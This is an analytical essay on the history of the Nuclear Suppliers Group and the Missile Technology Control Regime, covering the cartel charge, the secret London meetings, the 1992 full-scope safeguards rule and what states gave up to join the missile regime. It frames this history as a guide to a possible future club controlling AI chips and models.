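# How outsider states have bargained with the nuclear and missile supplier groups, and what this suggests for an AI club

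## How supplier groups work and what the cartel charge means

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) are informal groups of exporting states with no founding treaty. The 48 members of the NSG agree on common rules for selling nuclear material and equipment, and the 35 members of the MTCR do the same for missiles, large drones and their parts. Both groups grew out of the worry that technology sold for civilian use could be used for weapons. A reactor bought for electricity can produce plutonium for a bomb, and a rocket built to launch satellites can carry a warhead.

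Many developing countries, as buyers in this trade, call the groups cartels. India, long a target of both groups, won a special exemption from the NSG's main rule in 2008 and joined the MTCR in 2016, but it remains outside the NSG. How it bargained matters beyond the nuclear field because governments could form a similar AI club, whose members would jointly decide who may buy advanced AI chips and who may train or use the strongest models.

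### The treaty bargain

The rules on nuclear trade begin with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), and those that join promise to work towards disarmament. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and in return gets a claim on peaceful nuclear technology. Two articles deal with trade, one restricting it and the other encouraging it.

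Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), bars each party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. Safeguards are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A state can accept them on a single imported reactor or on all its nuclear activities (full-scope safeguards).

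Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and commits the parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann 2025) recounts the decades-long dispute over how much this promises. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing states, reads it as a duty on suppliers to share. The United States argued in 2005 that the right is not unconditional, and that a supplier may first judge whether a deal fits the treaty's aims. France held in 2004 that the right covers only non-sensitive items, though it also warned against "unduly stringent rules" on those. The text doesn't settle the dispute because "fullest possible" leaves open who decides what is possible.

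India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. India has nuclear weapons, but because it first tested in 1974, the treaty's terms make it a non-nuclear-weapon state, and any rule written for such states applies to it. India could still buy nuclear goods for a long time, because suppliers read Article III.2 as allowing sales to a non-party with safeguards on the imported item alone, even if the buyer did other nuclear work without safeguards. The NSG ended this practice in 1992.

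### How the NSG works

The NPT's drafters never defined "especially designed or prepared". Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, and listed the items whose export would "trigger" safeguards. They also wanted to keep firms from losing contracts to rivals whose governments had looser export rules. The NSG began separately, with meetings of seven suppliers in London in 1975. According to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, one aim was to bind important suppliers that had not joined the NPT, above all France.

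The group's guidelines have two parts. Part 1, published in 1978, covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and centrifuges. Before a member licenses a sale, the buyer's government must formally assure it that the item will not contribute to any nuclear explosive, and must protect the item against theft. Re-exports must meet the same conditions. Since 1992, non-nuclear-weapon states have also needed full-scope safeguards. The terms are stricter for enrichment and reprocessing, which can make both reactor fuel and material for bombs. Part 2, which dates from 1992, covers dual-use goods such as valves, pumps, lasers and machine tools, which ordinary factories need and a weapons programme could use. For these goods, licensing officers weigh the risk, considering for instance whether the item suits its declared purpose and whether the buyer has a record of clandestine purchasing.

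Meeting the listed conditions does not entitle a buyer to a sale. Under a principle the members adopted in 1994, a government should authorise a transfer only if it is satisfied that the transfer would not contribute to proliferation, and the buyer's good standing in the NPT may not be enough to satisfy it. In 2004 the members added a "catch-all" control for goods that appear on no list.

Suppose a German firm wants to export a listed pump. It applies to the German government, which checks the sale against the NSG guidelines and national law and decides whether to allow it. The NSG takes no part in that decision. If Germany refuses, it notifies the other members, and any member that later gets the same request from the same buyer consults Germany before answering. Otherwise, the buyer could go from exporter to exporter until one said yes.

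Members take all group decisions by consensus, at a plenary once a year. The group has no secretariat (Japan's mission in Vienna handles the paperwork), and nobody verifies that members apply the rules. One member can therefore keep an applicant out, but the group cannot reliably stop a member's exports. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* records that Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India in January 2001 even though 32 of the then 34 members had declared that this would contradict its commitments.

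### How the missile regime works

The G7 countries founded the MTCR in 1987. Its strictest rules apply to Category I, which covers complete rockets and drones that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, plus their major subsystems, such as rocket stages and guidance sets. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer*, members apply a "strong presumption to deny" such exports whatever their purpose. They make rare exceptions after the buyer's government gives binding undertakings, but they do not export factories for Category I items. Members decide case by case whether to license exports in Category II, which covers lesser components and some smaller systems.

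The MTCR guidelines contain an assurance that they are "not designed to impede national space programs", so long as those programmes could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. But the MTCR's summary puts space launch vehicles in Category I along with ballistic missiles, so the proviso removes most of the assurance for a country that wants to buy a launcher.

The group otherwise works like the NSG. Members agree on a common control list by consensus, each government licenses its own exports, and the rules are not legally binding. Members also follow a "no-undercut" policy, under which a government consults before exporting a listed item that another member has reported refusing to export.

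### Member, adherent, waiver holder, outsider

A state can relate to a supplier group in four ways, including adherence and receiving a waiver. Adherence is a state's unilateral promise to follow the group's rules without having a vote in it. A waiver exempts one named state from a rule without making it a member.

| Position | What it may buy | What it sees | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|---|
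| Member | Listed items, on the same formal conditions as outsiders | Refusal notices, reports on suspicious purchasing, draft rules | Everything, including admissions, with a power to block |
| Adherent | No more than before it adhered | Published rules and lists, briefings | Nothing |
| Waiver holder (India, in the NSG) | Nuclear items for safeguarded civil sites, without full-scope safeguards | Published rules, plus consultations with the chair | Nothing |
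| Plain outsider | Part 1 nuclear items only with full-scope safeguards, apart from narrow exceptions for reactor safety and pre-1992 contracts; dual-use goods and missile parts case by case | Published rules and lists, briefings | Nothing |

Membership gives buyers little formal advantage, as the column on buying shows, although the word "cartel" may suggest otherwise. Most NSG members lack a complete fuel cycle and import heavily, and they must give the same assurances as any other buyer. MTCR members have stated that membership carries no entitlement to another member's technology. Bauer and Maletta note in *The export control regimes* that a seat in the MTCR may still count in a buyer's favour when a supplier assesses the risk of a sale. Access to information and a vote in the group are firmer benefits.

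The NSG says that adhering to its guidelines brings "no rights or privileges". A state that adheres to the MTCR commits itself in writing to control everything on the list, including items that members add later, according to the invitation quoted in WorldECR's *Ringing the changes*. Governments still adhere because a 2004 Security Council resolution obliges every UN member to control such exports, and copying a tested list is easier than writing one. The NSG also counts earlier adherence as a factor if the state applies to join. India, Israel, Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates have declared adherence to the NSG guidelines, and the MTCR's *Membership* page lists Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents.

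A state can hold more than one of these positions in the same group, and different positions in different groups. India is a member of the MTCR, but in the NSG it is an adherent and a waiver holder. China is a member of the NSG but not of the MTCR.

To enter the NSG a state needs the consent of every member. When they consider an applicant, members are supposed to weigh five factors, among others:

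- It can supply items on the group's lists, or such goods pass through its territory.
- It acts in accordance with the guidelines.
- It has export controls with a basis in law.
- It belongs to the NPT, to one of the regional treaties that set up nuclear-weapon-free zones, or to "an equivalent international nuclear non-proliferation agreement", complies fully with it and, "as appropriate", has full-scope safeguards.
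- It supports international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them.

These factors are not strict requirements, so there is room to argue over whether a state outside the NPT can qualify. MTCR members consider whether an applicant has a lasting commitment to non-proliferation, has effective export controls and enforces them, and would strengthen the wider effort by joining. They do not list any treaty that an applicant must have joined.

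### Three versions of the cartel charge

In economics, a cartel is an agreement among would-be competitors to fix prices, limit quantities or divide up the market, so that each earns more than competition would allow. OPEC, whose members agree on how much oil to pump, is the usual example. On paper, neither supplier group does any of this. The NSG has no mechanism for limiting supply, and its members compete with one another for nuclear business.

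The sharing of refusals comes closer to what a cartel does. Competition lawyers call it a group boycott when sellers agree not to serve a customer that one of them has turned away. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks, describes the MTCR's version as a way "to ensure no commercial advantage" for members that might otherwise pick up the refused sale. In effect, members have agreed not to compete by running looser checks on buyers. A safety standard also limits that kind of competition, so the resemblance to a boycott alone proves little. The charge depends on whom the agreement hurts and why. People who say "cartel" attribute at least three motives to members: profit, political control and status, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

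One version of the cartel charge is that members restrict sales to protect their own industries. It would gain support if outsiders paid more than members for the same goods, if suppliers divided customers among themselves, or if members refused buyers with full-scope safeguards and clean records mainly where those buyers might become competitors. The motive is hard to judge in the case of enrichment, because a government worried about bombs and a government protecting its fuel exporters would both refuse to sell the plant. To tell the two motives apart, one would have to know whether members refuse each other as readily and whether the refused buyer can get fuel at a market price. Open price competition between members would count against the charge, as would refusals that fall on unsafeguarded programmes.

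In September 2025 the US State Department began to treat export requests for certain large drones like requests for fighter aircraft, which frees them from the MTCR's presumption of denial, as CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* explains. The change could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia, according to a Reuters report quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. This supports the suspicion that powerful members loosen the rules when they have something to sell. But it is poor evidence of a cartel in the economic sense, because a cartel member that sells more than the others agreed to is cheating on the cartel.

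A separate complaint, about political control, is that members use refusals, or the threat of them, to reward friends and press rivals on matters unrelated to weapons. The Non-Aligned states object to such "politically motivated" restrictions. The natural test is to compare buyers with similar safeguards and records but different alliances, and see whether refusals follow the alliances or the safeguards, but few buyers match closely enough. Pakistan complains that NSG members favour India, but its critics point to its own proliferation record, so unequal treatment of the two doesn't show that politics is the cause. Demands for unrelated concessions would be stronger evidence. Italy's resistance to India's entry into the MTCR, reportedly tied to a dispute over two Italian marines, looks like such a demand.

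Both versions are hard to test because the same data are missing. Maletta and colleagues point out that the NSG does not collect or publish figures on its members' approvals and refusals, and members have not agreed to share their refusal notices even with the IAEA, some citing commercially sensitive information. The group says that almost all refusals concern states with unsafeguarded programmes, which may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

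The complaint about status is that some states write rules for others, who have no say in them. This complaint can be assessed without secret figures, and the NSG partly concedes it. The group acknowledges, in an account of itself reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, that non-members had no part in drawing up the guidelines. It says members "understand the reasons for these concerns" but denies any aim of withholding technology. The rules also reach well beyond the group. The NSG's chair reported that 79 UN member states had adopted nuclear control lists by 2015.

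Evidence can still show how closed and how uneven the arrangement is. The cartel charge is weaker if any state that meets the published factors can join. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has grown from seven members to 48, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which suggests that they can. The charge is stronger if members bend the rules for themselves or for states they favour. Since 2011, under the group's guidelines, buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology should have an additional protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Brazil has refused to sign one, but the guidelines also allow a regional inspection arrangement instead, apparently meaning the one Brazil shares with Argentina. As a member, Brazil could have blocked a text it objected to, which an outsider could not have done.

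The Non-Aligned states want "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements" to replace the groups. Maletta and colleagues doubt that this would work, because a UN body would presumably also need consensus, among far more governments, and would struggle to keep technical lists up to date. That is a practical reason to leave the rules to a smaller group, even if the complaint about status were entirely correct.

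## The secret London meetings and the first protests, 1974 to 1992

The suppliers' choice of a small, closed group goes back to India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974, which India called a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s and that used American heavy water. Neither country had put IAEA safeguards on it, partly because the deal was older than the agency. A month after the test, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. The remark appears in *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), the historian William Burr's account of the NSG's founding for the National Security Archive.

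### A buyer's market

India got its technology by shopping around. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that nuclear weapons spread faster when sellers compete, because each expects a rival to take any order it refuses. A buyer with ten possible suppliers can choose 210 different groups of four to compete against each other.

India had fewer suppliers to choose from, but Gheorghe finds that it used the competition among them to get lower prices and looser terms of use. In 1951 a British diplomat complained that Britain was "running a bad third" to the French and the Americans, and in 1955 Britain gave India a better reactor design than the French one. In July 1955, while Washington was arranging to supply a reactor, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy commission, accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials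 would then neither confirm nor deny that they had a Soviet deal.

The sellers knew what was happening to them. When Canada was preparing an offer for Romania in the late 1960s, the director general of its state reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?"

By the mid-1970s, suppliers were offering more than reactors. Fred McGoldrick recounts in *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* that West Germany had agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology, and France was proposing reprocessing plants for Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States could not stop such sales by tightening its own rules. President Gerald Ford acknowledged in his *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (1976) that the country now supplied less than half of all reactor exports. Kissinger warned in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* that if Washington imposed new conditions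 alone, "less committed nations" would take the market. Washington would then lose the order and its influence over the buyer.

### What France got for attending

Western suppliers had tried to coordinate before. *Finally a functional regime* (Ian Stewart, 2025), drawing on the historian Isabelle Anstey, describes a group that met in the 1960s after India began looking for a power reactor. The group produced no common controls because France insisted on judging each sale for itself.

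In 1974 Kissinger's advisers offered him a choice between a large, publicised conference and a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear states. He chose the quiet meeting, and Washington invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. France mattered most because it had refused to sign the NPT, it was a major exporter, and the Japanese and West Germans were unlikely to come without it. France became a founding member, but before the first meeting its officials told the Americans that they feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear "haves" and ganging up on countries outside the treaty.

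In December 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing raised a more practical worry with Ford and Kissinger. He complained that COCOM, the committee through which Western governments vetted exports to communist countries, had once taken three years over an electronics sale to Poland. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger replied that he didn't want anything like COCOM. He said that once the suppliers had agreed on common safeguards, they could sell "all the reactors they can", and that he only wanted to prevent "competition in safeguards".

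France still asked for assurances, and in April 1975 Kissinger promised in writing that the suppliers would decide by consensus, that no decision would affect contracts already signed, and that the meetings would stay informal and confidential. France also wanted favours outside the talks. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council* lists three, including easier American rules on reactor sales to the Soviet bloc. Elliott and Lodal thought France would see concessions partly as a reward for attending.

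France could ask for this much because it had a good outside option, meaning what a party gets if there is no deal. It could keep selling reactors on its own, and the group would have been little use to the other countries if France had stayed out. The consensus rule began as a promise to France, which had refused to join the NPT. Today the rule lets a single member keep India out of the NSG.

Giscard also said it would be important to include India in the talks. Kissinger thought India would accept a multilateral arrangement but not safeguards that applied only to itself. In November 1975 the seven discussed bringing in "customer" countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but decided nothing. They passed over Australia because inviting one uranium seller would have meant inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon too. Washington hesitated over Brazil partly because it did not want to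 discuss Brazil in front of the Soviet Union. These were reasons of convenience, so arguing that it met the criteria would not have helped an outsider much at this stage.

### What the guidelines required

At the first London meeting, in April 1975, the seven quickly agreed on the basic conditions of sale. At the second, in June, they sought common rules to avoid unfair competition, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 13-18 from FCO 66754* (2023), an online archive's summary of the British record. Canada, whose reactor had produced India's plutonium, wanted suppliers to demand full-scope safeguards from every buyer. France refused, calling this "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations".

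By Britain's count, four of the seven countries favoured full-scope safeguards and two more would go along if France did. France, the most permissive large seller, therefore set the limit for all seven. After the April meeting, Elliott and Lodal reported that the other countries would not accept stricter conditions than France, whatever they thought of the idea. Presumably they did not want to lose orders to French firms.

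British officials sought a compromise through a scheme they called "contamination". Any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards, so a buyer that used imported fuel widely would have inspectors in most of its plants. The French thought a version of this could achieve "the practical equivalent" of Canada's proposal, but the suppliers never agreed on a compromise. Washington stayed out of the dispute because Kissinger had promised not to isolate France.

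The suppliers agreed on the text in November 1975. By the time the IAEA published it in February 1978, the group had grown to fifteen governments. The table compares the text with the rules the group adopted in 1992.

| Subject | Guidelines published in 1978 | Rules from 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosives | Buyer's government promises not to make any | Same |
| Safeguards | On listed items that the buyer imports | On all the buyer's nuclear activities, with exceptions |
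| Enrichment and reprocessing | Suppliers show "restraint"; buyer needs the supplier's consent to enrich uranium above 20% | Still "restraint" |
| Dual-use goods | No controls | Separate list and guidelines |
| Contact between suppliers | Consultations on sensitive cases | Annual meetings and notices of refused sales |

The 1978 rules applied only to sales to non-nuclear-weapon states. Britain had entered the talks wanting to protect its position as a nuclear-weapon state and spare its industry unnecessary burdens. Nonproarchive's *Pages 27-30 from FCO 66912* (2023) recounts that in April 1977 Canada proposed making the rules binding and replacing "should" with "shall". The suppliers kept the rules voluntary.

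The guidelines did not prohibit the sales that had caused the most alarm. In September 1975 Elliott and Lodal told Kissinger that the expected agreement would allow West Germany's deal with Brazil and France's deals with Pakistan and South Korea. When Kissinger objected to the Pakistani plant the next March, France's foreign minister replied that the sale was in keeping with the London principles, according to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*.

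Washington stopped two of the deals by other means. It threatened to withhold finance for South Korea's reactors and to end nuclear trade, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. France agreed to withdraw its offer if compensated. Seoul began to back down in January 1976. In March 1977, France told Pakistan it was cancelling the reprocessing plant. West Germany kept its agreement with Brazil and remained uneasy about an American proposal for a moratorium on such sales.

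### The first protests

The Financial Times reported on the state of the secret talks in October 1975, and further leaks followed. In the suppliers' own files, American diplomats wrote of Third World concern about a "secret cartel", and British officials expected the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the United Nations, to attack the NSG as a "discriminatory organisation of the nuclear haves and have-nots". India had objected to IAEA safeguards on similar grounds in the 1950s.

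Much of the complaint was accurate. The suppliers met in secret, and no buyer from the developing world took part. The conditions also went beyond the NPT, as McGoldrick acknowledges, because the treaty requires safeguards on exports but not restraint in selling fuel plants or protection of the material against theft. Whether the suppliers were wrong to add conditions depends on what Article IV promises, which has long been disputed.

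The suppliers answered the charge of secrecy by publishing the guidelines. According to a State Department telegram (1977), American officials had been reluctant because readers would see that the guidelines did not require full-scope safeguards, but they wanted to dispel talk of a cartel. Buyers could now read the rules, but they still had no part in writing them.

France also answered the charge of discrimination by insisting that the same guidelines apply to buyers inside and outside the NPT. This suited India, which could go on buying without full-scope safeguards. It did less for developing countries that had joined the treaty. They had already accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and now faced the same restraint on enrichment and reprocessing as countries that had not joined. Developing countries therefore had different interests in full-scope safeguards, which would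 have added no burden for treaty members and would have removed an advantage India had over them.

At the NPT's second review conference in 1980, the Group of 77 argued that the suppliers' extra conditions were contrary to Article IV. The conference ended without an agreed final document, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The main cause was disagreement over disarmament. That same year, the IAEA's board set up the Committee on Assurances of Supply, in which buyers did have seats. They wanted long-term promises of fuel and technology that a supplier could not change on its own. Suppliers replied that secure supply had to come with firm commitments against proliferation. The committee stopped work in 1987 without agreeing on principles.

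The buyers had reason to want such promises. Kissinger warned Ford in 1976 that customers would rely less on the United States if it toughened conditions after both sides had agreed on them. Congress did that in 1978, when it made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports, including those under existing agreements. India depended on American fuel for its reactors at Tarapur, and France took over the supply in the early 1980s.

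### Fourteen years without a meeting

President Jimmy Carter, who took office in January 1977, reversed Kissinger's approach and pressed the group to adopt full-scope safeguards. Britain and the Soviet Union proposed a joint draft that April, and most delegations other than the French supported it, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023). French opposition may have spared other governments from objecting openly. Nonproarchive's *Pages 13-14 from FCO 66912* (2023) records that a British official expected that Switzerland, Italy, West Germany and Japan might still resist even if France gave way.

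France talked of withdrawing and said that the group had "fully achieved" its objectives. After September 1977 the full group did not meet again until 1991. French diplomats argued that another meeting would revive "all of the old feelings among the non-members", so the protests had some effect. But France had its own reasons for wanting the group to stop, and the developing countries' anger was a convenient argument. Carter's government had also shifted its attention to an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that this had put off the dispute over safeguards.

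Pakistan benefited because the guidelines did not cover inverters. Factories and lifts use these electrical devices, but they can also drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. British officials knew from 1976 that Pakistan was trying to buy them. Britain imposed its own export control and then approached the governments of other possible manufacturers one at a time. It avoided the NSG partly because France preferred informal contacts and partly because it did not want to give the Soviet Union an opening with Pakistan. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

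McGoldrick reports that Argentina and Brazil, also outside the NPT, gave large contracts to suppliers that did not ask for full-scope safeguards. The suppliers had failed to agree on this condition, so buyers could still play them off against each other over it.

### Did the suppliers divide the market?

Gheorghe calls the NSG a "highly effective suppliers' cartel", by which she means a set of rules that great powers impose on sellers so that buyers cannot bargain down the safeguards, rather than a scheme to raise profits. She supports this with a count of nuclear sales from 1945 to 2014. Of the ten states that acquired nuclear weapons in that period, seven had done so by 1974 and only two more had done so by 1990. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975, while the market for reactors stayed more competitive.

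The evidence suggests that the suppliers agreed only on minimum conditions for selling reactors. Kissinger told Giscard that each country would make its own sales, and the guidelines contain no quotas, prices or allocation of customers. Some Americans wanted to go further. In *Market-sharing approach to the world nuclear sales problem*, Senator Abraham Ribicoff (1976) discussed dividing the world's reactor orders among the suppliers. He had to deal with the objections that this would break American antitrust law, that other suppliers would refuse, and that developing countries would see a nuclear cartel and buy elsewhere. The suppliers did not adopt the idea.

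Enrichment and reprocessing are a harder case, because here the suppliers did agree to sell less. Kissinger wanted such plants to be located in supplier nations, which would leave other countries buying fuel services from them. His advisers also expected France to see that new enrichment plants abroad would undermine its own investments. So the Americans saw a commercial motive for restraint, at least for France. But France and West Germany, the two countries with the most plants to sell, resisted, and France wanted compensation for giving up the Korean sale, which it would not have needed if it had expected to profit from restraint.

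Gheorghe probably credits the group with too much. She treats 1975 to 1990 as a period of strong regulation, although the group did not meet for most of it. The Korean and Pakistani deals collapsed under direct American pressure, after an agreement that would have permitted both. She also writes that a transfer does not go ahead if one member objects. COCOM worked that way, but Kissinger had promised France that the new group would not. Her figures fit equally well with an account in which the guidelines set minimum conditions and Washington dealt with the worst cases itself.

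### The 1992 rule

The Gulf War brought the suppliers back together. Iraq had bought equipment for a secret nuclear weapons programme from Western firms, and much of it was dual-use goods that the 1978 guidelines did not cover. The group met in The Hague in March 1991. A Soviet representative in Vienna had suggested that it should instead include major customers such as India. Moscow regretted the absence of emerging suppliers but welcomed the old group's return.

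The United States and Germany already required full-scope safeguards. France had changed its mind by March 1991 and was ready to accept them, and it joined the NPT in August 1992. Developing countries inside the treaty had also had some say. At the 1990 NPT review conference, a committee had called on suppliers to demand full-scope safeguards from non-nuclear-weapon states, though the conference again adopted no final declaration. This weakens the claim that the suppliers simply imposed the rule on the developing world.

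In spring 1992 in Warsaw, the NSG made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. Stewart argues that the decision was easy by then because France was entering the NPT, so the rule would not disturb trade among members. The burden fell on outsiders such as India, which could comply only by opening its whole nuclear programme to inspectors. That would have meant giving up its weapons option.

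The exception for existing contracts resembled France's 1975 demand that new rules not apply to earlier deals. Russia later justified reactor sales to India by pointing to a 1988 agreement. McGoldrick objects that this agreement was a general framework with no commitment to supply anything.

Argentina had still not joined the NPT when it and Brazil agreed in December 1991 to IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. By June 1993 the NSG had 29 members and was considering Argentina's application to join, according to Nonproarchive's *Page 91 from FCO 177-1350* (2023).

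## What states paid to join the missile regime, 1987 to 2004

In 1993 Argentina was also trying to join the MTCR, whose members asked more of it than NSG members did. It had to hand over the parts of a missile. Other applicants gave up satellite launchers, old Soviet rockets or an export deal, and a few gave up very little.

### Why launchers count as missiles

The United States began restricting rocket exports in 1972, when it banned the sale of technology for satellite launchers and offered to launch other countries' satellites at cost. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, attributes this policy to the threat from missiles and growing competition in the launch business. The United States therefore had a commercial interest in restricting rocket technology 15 years before the MTCR existed.

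Several developing countries moved closer to long-range missiles. South Korea tested one in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and India launched a satellite on its own SLV-3 rocket in 1980. In late 1982 the Reagan administration opened talks with Britain on limiting missile exports, and Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany soon joined. The Soviet Union was also a major supplier, but it was not invited.

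Argentina had just sunk British ships with French missiles in the Falklands War. Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, thinks this made the seven governments more willing to restrict exports that might be used against one of them. They agreed on controls in 1985, but France delayed the announcement by demanding American concessions over a treaty banning nuclear weapons from the South Pacific. The rules they announced in April 1987 were almost identical to those the United States already applied.

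The negotiators spent a year and a half on satellite launchers. Richard Speier, a US Defense Department official who took part, writes in *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?* that restricting peaceful launchers might reduce support for the group, but that launchers and long-range missiles use interchangeable hardware, technology and factories. The seven governments decided to restrict both equally.

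The record of developing countries supports Speier on the engineering. India used the first stage of its SLV-3 satellite launcher in the Agni missile, first tested in 1989. *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR* (Bowen, 1996) reports that Brazilian firms derived two families of ballistic missiles from the country's research rockets.

These countries were angry that members kept their own rockets and went on trading in them. The United States supplied Britain with Trident missiles, for example, while Brazil's air force complained in 1988 that the MTCR was delaying its satellite launcher, the VLS. U. R. Rao, the head of India's space agency, called the group "blatantly discriminatory". Speier answers that a country can buy launches on a competitive market without owning a rocket. That works for a country that only wants its satellites in orbit, but not for one that wants to sell launches.

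In 1990 the US Congress gave outsiders a more pressing reason to cooperate by passing a law that required the president to penalise those who traded in controlled missile goods. As Ozga explains, the law applied when both the seller and the buyer were outside the group, so members, and adherents that the United States recognised, had some protection from it.

### The engines Russia sold to India

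In 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to supply the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) with two cryogenic engines and the technology to make more. A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and gets more push from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines do. India needed one to put heavy communications satellites into high orbits. But the propellants must stay extremely cold, so the engine is a poor choice for a missile that has to stand ready to fire. According to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), no country has fielded a missile with such an engine.

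Russia inherited the contract. Down To Earth's *Rocket row will delay space plan* reports that President Boris Yeltsin suspended the transfer on 18 April 1992 after American threats, and that Russia promised ten days later to resume it. Russia and India both offered to let international inspectors check whether the deal complied with the MTCR. The United States did not accept the offer but sent its own team to Russia.

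On 11 May the United States imposed sanctions on both agencies, including a two-year ban on licensed American exports to them and imports from them, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992). The department said that the transfer was inconsistent with the guidelines and that the other members agreed. The guidelines support this reading because they cover large rocket engines whatever their purpose. A spokesman said Washington could waive the sanctions if the parties ended the deal, according to a briefing kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

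In June 1993 Washington decided to sanction more Russian firms, then suspended the sanctions for a month to allow time for a settlement. A compromise in July let Russia deliver finished engines but not the means of making them. Russia also promised to follow the MTCR guidelines from November, and could expect more work with the American space programme in return. These terms roughly matched the guidelines, which are stricter about factories than about finished goods.

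Russia's parliament was furious, and its chairman called the possible loss of the rocket contract with India "a national disgrace", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*. Yuri Koptev, who had led the Russian space team in the talks, defended the outcome. He estimated that American goodwill would bring Russia about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). He added that cancelling would remove a potential competitor to Russia and the United States in the launch market.

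Koptev's last remark is some of the best evidence for the version of the cartel charge that concerns profit. But it is better evidence of Russia's motives than of America's, because he was trying to win over an angry parliament. Washington had also objected in October 1989 when France, an ally and a member of the regime, offered India cryogenic technology, so it was not simply trying to take business from Russia. Still, some Americans may have wanted to keep India out of the launch market.

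India had little part in the settlement, but it renegotiated its contract with Russia. It received seven flight engines and two mock-ups for ground tests instead of two engines and the technology, according to the aviation news service FlightGlobal. Its new launcher, the GSLV, first flew in 2001 with a Russian engine. The first flight of an Indian cryogenic engine failed in April 2010, and the second put a satellite into orbit in January 2014, more than twenty years after the settlement.

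It is less clear that the controls slowed India's missiles. Ozga credits the MTCR with delaying them. But Sidhu points out that India's government justified its missile programme partly by the need to withstand foreign embargoes, and A. P. J. Kalam, who ran the programme, said in 1991 that one of its aims was to combat the MTCR.

### What each entrant gave up

Sixteen Western countries joined the regime between 1989 and early 1993, mostly without having to bargain. Ireland made none of the most sensitive items and joined partly so that traders could not route parts through it. Members demanded more from countries that had missile programmes.

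| State | Joined | Gave up | Kept | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1993 | Condor II missile and its engine factory | A civilian space agency | American sponsorship |
| South Africa | September 1995 | Long-range missiles, satellite launchers and the plants for them | Shorter-range missile work | Access to high-technology markets; money for demolition |
| Russia | 1995 | Sale of engine technology to India | Its whole missile force | American space business |
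| Brazil | October 1995 | SS series of ballistic missiles | VLS launcher | Prospect of launcher technology; US waiver of sanctions on its Russian supplier |
| Ukraine | 1998 | Turbine sale to Iran | Right to produce missiles | American nuclear and space cooperation |
| South Korea | 2001 | Ballistic missiles above the MTCR threshold | Those below it | A looser American range limit |

Argentina had been developing the Condor II with Egypt and Iraq, using European suppliers. It announced the end of the programme in May 1991 and passed an export control decree in April 1992. Four officials from member governments then inspected its controls. Their report was received positively, but the members still did not admit Argentina. In March 1993 they invited it to join on condition that it give up the Condor equipment.

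Argentina had already shipped many of the parts to Spain in January, but the United States noticed that some were missing. Air force officers had held them back, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), and the government sent them on only in September. Argentina had also accepted limits on launchers. In 2008, about fifteen years later, American diplomats complained that a new Argentine rocket and a fuel plant at the old Condor site seemed inconsistent with those limits, according to a U.S. State Department cable (2008).

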